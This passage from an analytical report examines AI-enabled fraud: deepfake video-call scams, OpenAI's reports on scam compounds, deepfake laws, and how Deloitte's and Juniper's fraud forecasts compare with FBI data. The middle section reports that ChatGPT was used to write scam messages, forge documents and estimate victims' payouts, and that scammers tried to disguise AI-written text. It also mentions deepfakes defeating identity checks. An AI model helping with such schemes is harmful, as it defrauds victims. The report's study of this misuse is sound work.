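3. On 26 March he sent more than US$499,000 to another company's account in Singapore. The offenders controlled this account and moved almost all of the money to Hong Kong.
4. On 27 March they asked for another US$1.4 million. He became suspicious and alerted his bank.
5. By 28 March police had frozen the money in Hong Kong. They also seized the US$5,000 or so left in Singapore.

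The deepfake worked, but the offenders did not keep the money. They might have kept it if they had waited longer before trying to get more.

In 2026, fraudsters used a fake video conference with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, to take at least S$4.9 million from one victim, according to Mothership's *Fake Zoom call with PM Wong* (2026). The victim first received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the Secretary to the Cabinet. The meeting was supposedly about the Strait of Hormuz, and the other participants appeared to include Singapore's president, Canada's foreign minister and people from the investment firm BlackRock. At the end, the fake prime minister acknowledged that the victim was there. Someone posing as a lawyer then contacted the victim and persuaded him to pay.

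The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) notes that the speakers' lips did not match their words, all the sound came from one account, and part of the Zoom logo was hidden. Police concluded that the offenders had laid false speech over videos prepared in advance. More than two years after the Arup fraud, this one still relied on a meeting in which the victim mostly listened. That may be because prepared video was good enough, as it had been for Arup. Offenders who can fake a live conversation may also be harder to detect, and so less likely to appear in police reports.

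*Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO Into Transferring* (International Business Times UK, October 2026) reported a larger loss than Arup's. The chief executive of a company in Singapore authorised a $36.3 million transfer for a fake acquisition after a WhatsApp call from someone posing as the chairman. A cloned voice would make such a call easier, but a good mimic or a bad connection might be enough. Unless police recover the call or the offender's software, it can be impossible to know whether to count such a case as AI fraud.

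### What OpenAI and the police have seen

Investigators can sometimes see how offenders use AI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, bans accounts that it links to scams and publishes reports on some of them. *Scam operations* (OpenAI, 2025) covers groups that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most had added AI to frauds they already knew how to run, and used it mainly to translate, write messages and produce social media posts.

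One group of scammers invented a conversation between an "investment expert" and several investors, and translated it from Chinese all at once. Anyone who joined the WhatsApp group would see about half a dozen accounts discussing their trades, much as the victim of the wire con saw a room full of fake gamblers. Some scammers also told ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. If translation and message-writing are the most common uses, IC3's count will miss much of offenders' AI use, because victims are unlikely to notice either.

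OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more automated scam. A group that very likely worked from Cambodia bought social media advertisements for a fake dating service and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to the messaging app Telegram, where staff and software kept the conversation going. A human "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write messages that pressed each man to pay for a series of "tasks". ChatGPT also produced daily reports that estimated how much the group could take from each victim in a final payment.

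This fits what workers from the compounds told Gressel and colleagues: gangs used AI for conversation but kept people in charge of collecting the money. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of men at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. For comparison, one of Gould's phone rooms took about $11,000 a day in the 1990s. OpenAI thought targeted advertising was a major reason people responded, and that AI-written content alone had not been decisive in any of the operations it studied.

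The same report describes a new version of the recovery room, in which scammers posing as lawyers used ChatGPT to make fake bar association cards. An associated website imitated IC3. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers another Cambodian network, which forged passports, legal notices and trading screens. The network also used ChatGPT to track workers' debts and fines.

Face-swapping appears more often in police cases. In October 2024 Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over romance scams that had taken about $46 million. When a victim asked for a video call, the scammers used face-swapping software to look like the woman in the photographs. UNODC reported the same year that mentions of deepfakes on criminal Telegram channels and markets had risen by more than 600 percent. The rise shows interest in the tools, but some of the mentions may be advertisements for software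 that nobody bought. Europol, the EU's police agency, warned in 2025 that AI was helping fraudsters write in many languages and impersonate people. It based this judgement on intelligence from national police forces and did not give the share of frauds that use AI.

OpenAI sees only the users it detects, and only what they type or upload. A gang that runs a freely available model on its own computers would not appear in OpenAI's records. The company's reports are therefore good evidence of what some gangs use AI for, but poor evidence of how many use it or what they earn. Its estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them calls for the same caution, because one use by a scammer may reach hundreds of people, and someone who asks whether a message is a scam is already suspicious.

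### Rules about AI voices and deepfakes

Fraud is a crime with or without AI, so rules aimed at AI mostly add new duties or make it easier to bring a case. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on telephone calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent before using one. The month before, voters in New Hampshire had received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

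The ruling lets people who receive such calls sue for at least $500 per call without proving that they lost money or were deceived. This helps against a company with an address and a bank account but does little against a caller abroad who hides his number. The Do Not Call registry has the same weakness.

The same month, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a rule that would have extended liability to companies that provided tools or services they knew, or had reason to know, someone would use for illegal impersonation. Suppliers are easier to find than swindlers, but such a rule would not remove free software that swindlers have already downloaded.

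Other governments have adopted labelling rules. Since September 2025 China has required visible labels on much AI-generated content, as well as hidden marks in the files. The EU's AI Act also includes a duty to disclose deepfakes. Swindlers won't label their own fake videos, so these rules could reduce fraud only through marks that the software adds automatically and that platforms or banks can detect. Offenders can avoid the marks by choosing software that doesn't add them.

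Some lawmakers prefer heavier penalties. In July 2025 Pennsylvania made "digital forgery" a crime, and a felony when the aim is to defraud. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, introduced in Congress that November, proposed higher maximum fines and prison terms for fraud committed with AI. Prosecutors would have to prove that the offender used AI, which may be difficult when the only evidence is the victim's memory of a call. They also have to find the offender, and the Arup investigation was still open in late 2025, according to the University of Hawaii–West Oahu.

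## Forecasts of AI fraud compared with the record

In May 2024, Deloitte's Center for Financial Services predicted that generative AI could help increase yearly US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The forecast, which journalists and security companies still quote, opens with the Arup fraud from four months earlier.

### How Deloitte reached $40 billion

Deloitte scored each of the 26 types of crime in IC3's annual report for how much generative AI might help offenders, then assumed a growth rate for each up to 2027. It based the rates on past trends and the judgement of its own fraud and risk specialists. It did this for conservative, base and aggressive scenarios, which differ in how far offenders adopt AI. Its description of the method gives neither the scores nor the growth rates, so outsiders can test only the totals.

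The $40 billion figure appears to come from Deloitte's aggressive scenario. Deloitte wrote "as much as" $40 billion in its conclusion. Richardson (2024), in *Scammers Using AI to Clone Voices, Drain Bank Accounts*, gives the base case as $30 billion, and Biometric Update's *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud* puts the conservative case at about $22 billion. Richardson wrote for a cryptocurrency news site, which is not an ideal source, but his figure falls between the other two.

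If losses grew at a steady rate in each scenario, they would follow these paths:

| Scenario | Losses in 2027 | Yearly growth from 2023 | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $22 billion | 16% | $16.5 billion |
| Base | $30 billion | 25% | $19.2 billion |
| Aggressive | $40 billion | 34% | $22.2 billion |

Deloitte gave the annual growth rate for its headline figure as 32 percent. At that rate, $12.3 billion would grow to $21.4 billion in 2025 and to only about $37 billion after four years. Rounding may explain why this falls short of the headline figure, and the shortfall is small compared with the $18 billion between the highest and lowest scenarios.

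### Total losses, not losses caused by AI

Deloitte's forecast seems to cover all losses that victims report to IC3, whether or not the offender used AI. Its starting figure matches the FBI's 2023 losses for the 26 types, which add up to $12.35 billion. Those losses include $60 million from ransomware and $14 million from threats of violence, and IC3 did not yet count complaints that mentioned AI. If the forecast covered only AI fraud, AI would have to account for every dollar reported in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out.

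Many people have read Deloitte's $40 billion forecast differently. Quartz described the figure as US banking losses, and Tech Brew's *Banks could lose billions to AI scammers, Deloitte predicts* also attributed the losses to banks in its headline. But American banks do not have to refund customers who were tricked into sending money, so customers bear much of the loss. *40 مليار دولار خسائر الاحتيال المدعوم بالذكاء الاصطناعي عالمياً 2027* (2026), in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, gives $40 billion as the worldwide loss from AI-supported fraud and credits a Dubai Future report. The older $40 billion figure for telemarketing fraud also spread without its definition.

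Deloitte's forecast doesn't show how much of the $40 billion in losses would be due to AI. All three of its scenarios assume that offenders adopt AI to some extent, so there is no scenario without AI to compare them with. Deloitte's statement that generative AI "could enable" the losses makes it easy to misread the full amount as caused by AI.

### The score after two years

IC3 recorded $20.9 billion in losses for 2025, above Deloitte's base path and below its aggressive one. The separate crime types for that year add up to $20.3 billion, which is more comparable with Deloitte's starting figure and closer to the base path. By either measure, Deloitte's forecast of the total has been fairly accurate so far. Losses in 2025 were already close to its conservative figure for 2027.

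The part about AI is much harder to check. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $0.9 billion of the 2025 total. If the $40 billion were a forecast of AI fraud, that amount would have to grow nearly sevenfold in 2026 and again in 2027. The count leaves out fraud in which victims didn't notice the AI, but it doesn't support attributing the whole total to AI.

Deloitte also made a narrower forecast that "generative AI email fraud" could cost about $11.5 billion by 2027 in the aggressive scenario, because AI would let offenders pursue many companies at once with the same resources. Losses have so far grown much more slowly than this implied. Deloitte's discussion concerned business email compromise, which cost $2.95 billion in 2023. Growth at a steady rate to $11.5 billion would have meant about $5.8 billion in 2025, but IC3 recorded $3.05 billion, or $3.3 billion with all phishing and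 spoofing losses included. To reach the forecast, losses from business email compromise would have to almost double in each of the next two years.

This figure appeared in November 2025 as a possible global loss in *AI-powered fraud could cost firms USD $11.5 billion by 2027* (Watson, 2025), which did not mention that it came from the most pessimistic scenario.

### Baselines for 2027

Three simple projections from the 2025 total give quite different baselines for judging whether $40 billion would be a surprise:

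| If losses after 2025 rise by | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| $4.3 billion a year, as they did in 2025 | $25 billion | $29 billion |
| 26% a year, the rate in 2025 | $26 billion | $33 billion |
| 38% a year, the average from 2015 to 2022 | $29 billion | $40 billion |

In the last row, the total keeps growing at its rate from before ChatGPT and reaches Deloitte's aggressive figure of $40 billion in 2027. Reaching that figure would therefore not by itself show that AI had changed anything.

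All three projections start in 2025, when AI may already have added to losses. Starting from 2022, when losses were $10.3 billion, avoids this problem. Growth of 26 percent a year would give about $33 billion in 2027, and 38 percent would give about $52 billion. Deloitte's aggressive scenario falls well inside this range, and its growth rate of 34 percent is lower than the average for the seven years before generative AI became widely available.

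Deloitte could reasonably answer that without AI, growth would have slowed much more, since losses can't keep rising by 38 percent a year. But that makes the forecast harder to test, because older causes could explain a total of $40 billion, and AI could still have added to a smaller one. A total of $60 billion would be much harder to explain without some new cause, though that cause need not be AI.

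### Evidence that would show an effect of AI

Comparing types of fraud is more useful than watching the total. If AI makes persuasion cheaper, losses should accelerate most where offenders have to hold long conversations or imitate someone. The FBI's figures for the main types are:

| Type | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $4.57 billion | $6.57 billion | $8.65 billion | +89% |
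| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion | +3% |
| Technical support | $925 million | $1.46 billion | $2.13 billion | +131% |
| Romance and confidence | $653 million | $672 million | $929 million | +42% |
| Government impersonation | $394 million | $406 million | $798 million | +102% |
| Employment | $70 million | $264 million | $363 million | +417% |

As expected, investment and technical-support fraud both grew faster than the total, which rose by about two-thirds, but neither has grown faster since 2023 than its own earlier average. Investment losses rose by an average of 58 percent a year from 2015 to 2023 and 38 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. Technical-support losses rose by an average of about 100 percent a year from 2019 to 2023 and 52 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. They rose by only about 15 percent in 2023 itself, so their growth did pick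 up afterwards. These figures do not rule out an effect of AI.

Government impersonation is a better candidate for an effect of AI. Losses hardly changed in 2024, then almost doubled in 2025, while complaints rose from 17,367 to 32,424. Cloned voices and fluent messages could have caused this, but so could a successful new script spreading among call centres, as happened when callers switched from impersonating the tax authority to impersonating the Social Security Administration. Only 260 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Two more years of such growth would be stronger evidence of AI's role, especially if police also found AI software when they arrested the callers.

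Victim surveys could provide stronger evidence, because their results don't depend on how many victims report to the FBI. The United States would need a new survey that repeated the questions and methods of an earlier one. In England and Wales, it would count in favour of an AI effect if frauds that depend on persuasion rose well above the present 1.7 million incidents a year and stayed there.

Many swindlers write poor Finnish or Hungarian, which should have protected people who speak only those languages, but AI translation removes much of that protection. If the prevalence of fraud rose faster in Finland and Hungary than in Britain after 2022, AI would be a more likely explanation than cryptocurrency or faster payments, which spread in all three countries.

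### A second forecast from Deloitte

In late 2025 Deloitte published another forecast, for American losses to authorised push payment fraud, in which victims are tricked into sending the money themselves. Using 20 of the FTC's 48 fraud categories, it estimated that these losses were $8.3 billion in 2024. It expected them to reach $14.9 billion in 2028 in a baseline scenario and $18.2 billion in an aggressive one, in which AI-driven fraud outpaces defences.

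These figures imply growth of about 16 and 22 percent a year, much less than in Deloitte's first aggressive scenario. Early data suggest that these rates may be too low. Losses of all kinds reported to the FTC rose 27 percent in 2025, according to *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report* (Apetrei, 2026). Investment scams, which made up more than half of Deloitte's 2024 estimate, rose from $5.7 billion to $7.9 billion in the FTC's figures (the latter reported by AARP). If the investment part of Deloitte's estimate grew at the same rate and the rest did not change, the 2025 total would be about $10.1 billion, which is already on the aggressive path.

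The record does not show that AI has outpaced the defences. Deloitte expected AI to drive growth in its baseline scenario too, so that scenario describes moderate growth with AI, not what would happen without it. Investment fraud also began growing fast well before generative AI. Deloitte estimates that losses from the authorised part of that fraud rose more than fourteenfold between 2020 and 2024.

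### Juniper's moving totals

Juniper Research, a British firm that sells market reports, has published forecasts of online payment fraud since before ChatGPT was released. An early one, reported by ICTbusiness, predicted that merchants worldwide would lose more than $25 billion in 2024, up from $17 billion in 2020. At that growth rate, losses for 2021 to 2025 would total about $115 billion. In July 2021, Juniper forecast a total of more than $206 billion for those five years (Dumasia, 2021, *Juniper Research reports payment frauds to exceed $206 billion by 2025*).

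A year later, Juniper forecast $343 billion in online payment fraud for 2023 to 2027, as Biometric Update's *Juniper forecasts online payment fraud jump despite widespread digital identity verification* reports. Its next five-year forecast was $362 billion, including $91 billion in 2028, according to iTnews' *Online payment fraud to exceed US$362 billion globally*. Juniper now listed AI among the new threats to merchants, but the new total was only 6 percent higher than the $343 billion it had forecast before ChatGPT was released.

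Juniper Research's press release *eCommerce Fraud to Exceed $107 Billion in 2029* (2024) forecast a rise from $44 billion in 2024 to $107 billion in 2029. It attributed the rise mainly to AI, and cited deepfakes that get past identity checks as a key threat. It also attributed some of the rise to "friendly fraud", in which customers cheat merchants, for example by claiming refunds they are not owed. This kind of fraud doesn't require AI, and the release does not divide the increase between the two causes. Finextra reported that AI would triple ecommerce fraud, but Juniper's figures show a 2.4-fold increase.

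Juniper's estimate of $44 billion for 2024 is three-quarters more than its earlier forecast of $25 billion. The forecast may have been too low, or Juniper may have widened its definition from merchants' losses to all ecommerce fraud. No agency counts this fraud worldwide, so the forecast can be checked only against Juniper's own later estimate, which is a poor test. Mastercard's *$362 billion in fraud* says that losses will reach $362 billion "by 2028", which many readers will take as the amount for that year. It is a five-year total, four times Juniper's figure for 2028 alone.

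### Who makes the forecasts

Most forecasters of AI fraud sell products or services to organisations that worry about fraud. Their forecasts may still be right, but few of them would gain by predicting that AI will make little difference. Official bodies have tended to issue warnings without numbers, as Europol did in 2025.

| Forecast | Date | Method | Forecaster's interest | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
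| Deloitte: US losses of $22–40 billion in 2027 | May 2024 | Assumed growth for each IC3 type | Advises banks on fraud | $20.9 billion in 2025, between the base and aggressive paths |
| Deloitte: email fraud of $11.5 billion in 2027, aggressive scenario | May 2024 | As above | As above | About half the level implied for 2025 |
| Deloitte: US authorised payment fraud of $14.9–18.2 billion in 2028 | Late 2025 | Scenarios for 20 FTC categories | As above | Probably at or above the aggressive path in 2025 |
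| Juniper: merchant losses of $206 billion, 2021–25 | July 2021 | Its own market forecasts | Sells reports on fraud prevention | Period over, no independent total |
| Juniper: ecommerce fraud of $107 billion in 2029 | October 2024 | As above | As above | No independent total |
| Juniper: digital goods fraud of $27 billion in 2030 | December 2025 | As above | As above | Too early |

Some forecasts are too vague to score. Experian, which sells identity checks as well as credit reports, named "machine-to-machine mayhem" as the top threat to companies in 2026, according to Fortune (2026), meaning that criminals would hide their software among the AI assistants that do people's shopping. Some of this will almost certainly happen, but the forecast gives no number or definition to judge it by.

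### When Bill Gates promised an end to spam

Forecasts about fraud technology have also been too hopeful. In January 2004, Bill Gates said at the World Economic Forum, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." Spam was then about 60 percent of email and rising, according to Datamation. A Microsoft spokesman said, more cautiously, that spam would become "almost an afterthought".

Spam was profitable because each message cost almost nothing to send, so Gates sensibly wanted to make bulk sending harder or more expensive. CBS News' *Gates* describes two of his methods, a puzzle only a person could solve and a calculation the sender's computer would have to perform. He also hoped for a system of small payments, according to CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*.

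The theory went wrong because spammers were using other people's computers. If each message required ten seconds of computing, someone who sends twenty emails a day would not notice, but a single computer would need about 110 years to send the 350 million messages in the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign. A botnet of 100,000 infected machines could have sent them in about ten hours, and the machines' owners would have paid for the electricity.

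Spam was still a nuisance five years after the speech, according to Prince (2009) in *Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow*. Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong* cites a later Microsoft report that 97 percent of all email was spam. But Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* reports that filters had greatly reduced the spam people saw. Gates was wrong about how much spam would be sent, though his prediction was closer to the truth if judged by how much people read. He did not predict how much money people would lose to email fraud. Those losses grew through targeted messages that neither puzzles nor small payments would have stopped.

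Phillips made the opposite mistake at the Post Office in 1899, when he warned of "gigantic" fraud if the Post Office stopped sending the confirming telegram. Fraud returned, but on a small scale. Both men understood which step of the fraud a measure would affect but misjudged how much difference it would make.

Estimates of phishing losses had a different weakness. The research firm Gartner surveyed about 4,500 American internet users and estimated that phishing had cost 3.6 million adults $3.2 billion in the year to August 2007. Like other survey totals, the estimate depended on few people, roughly a hundred who said they had lost money. Losses reported to IC3 in complaints of every kind had totaled only $183 million in 2005. Under-reporting could explain most of that gap, and so could a few exaggerated answers. A forecast projected from Gartner's figure would have repeated its error. Deloitte's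 choice of IC3 data was better in this respect because, although the series is incomplete, the FBI updates it every year.

### Does AI break the pattern?

There is a serious argument that AI will affect fraud differently from earlier technologies, which would make past growth a less reliable baseline. The telegraph, telephone and email carried swindlers' messages, but people still had to compose most of them. Gangs had to recruit, pay or imprison people who could keep a victim talking. In the Myanmar operation that Gressel and colleagues described, 87 percent of the staff did this work. If the same share applied to the 220,000 people whom the UN estimated gangs were holding in Myanmar and Cambodia, about 190,000 of them were there mainly to talk to victims.

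Software that could do their job for a few cents would remove that limit. A gang could grow as fast as it could rent computing power, and could work in any language. A better model would also improve all of the gang's conversations at once, whereas Gould had to find and train each good salesman separately. Robocalls automated the opening pitch, but a recording could not respond to the listener's doubts. AI can respond to them, so it automates persuasion too.

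AI may also help with steps in a fraud that earlier technologies did not, such as getting past identity checks. In 2024 thieves took $11 million from a customer's account at the cryptocurrency exchange OKX in 25 minutes. The exchange's founder, Star Xu, blamed a gang that used deepfakes to get past facial recognition, according to Biometric Update. Investigators had not confirmed this when the article appeared. If Xu was right, the gang did not have to persuade the customer of anything.

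AI shopping assistants could give swindlers a new target. In Experian's 2026 survey, which Apetrei describes, 31 percent of consumers said they had used AI tools for online shopping and transactions. A swindler who found a way to make one popular assistant pay a fake shop could repeat the trick on everyone who uses it, until the company fixed the fault. People are more cautious with larger decisions. Only 17 percent were comfortable relying on AI for financial services, which for now limits how much a deceived assistant could lose.

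The main reply is that the difficulty of persuading victims may not have been what limited fraud. Forced labour had already made conversation very cheap for the compounds, but they still had to move money through banks and exchanges that could freeze it. AI also helps those institutions defend themselves. Deloitte reports that JPMorgan uses language models to look for signs of email compromise, and that Mastercard's software checks transactions against a trillion data points. Nobody has shown that these systems are why losses from business email compromise have stayed level, but it would help explain the level losses if payment checks matter more than the quality of the email.

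The record since 2022 also supports the sceptics. Workers in scam compounds were using ChatGPT every day by late 2024, yet reported fraud losses in the United States grew more slowly than before ChatGPT existed. If the main limit on fraud had been poor writing or the number of conversations scammers could hold, losses should have been growing at least somewhat faster by the end of 2025.

Three years without an acceleration in fraud are good evidence about the effect of AI as a writing aid, but much weaker evidence about what software that runs a whole fraud could do by 2027. The gangs in Gressel and colleagues' study kept people in charge because of the models' cost and the risk of mistakes, and both matter less as models become cheaper and more reliable. Many of the losses reported in 2025 also came from frauds that began months earlier, with older models.

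If persuasion was the main limit on fraud, cheap AI should bring many more victims, including people with too little money to have been worth a worker's time, so the average loss should fall. The FBI's figures for 2025 moved slightly in that direction, although people becoming more willing to report fraud could have the same effect. If collecting the money is the main limit, gangs will find more willing victims than they can collect from, and their competition for bank accounts and laundering services should raise the fees that mules and launderers charge.
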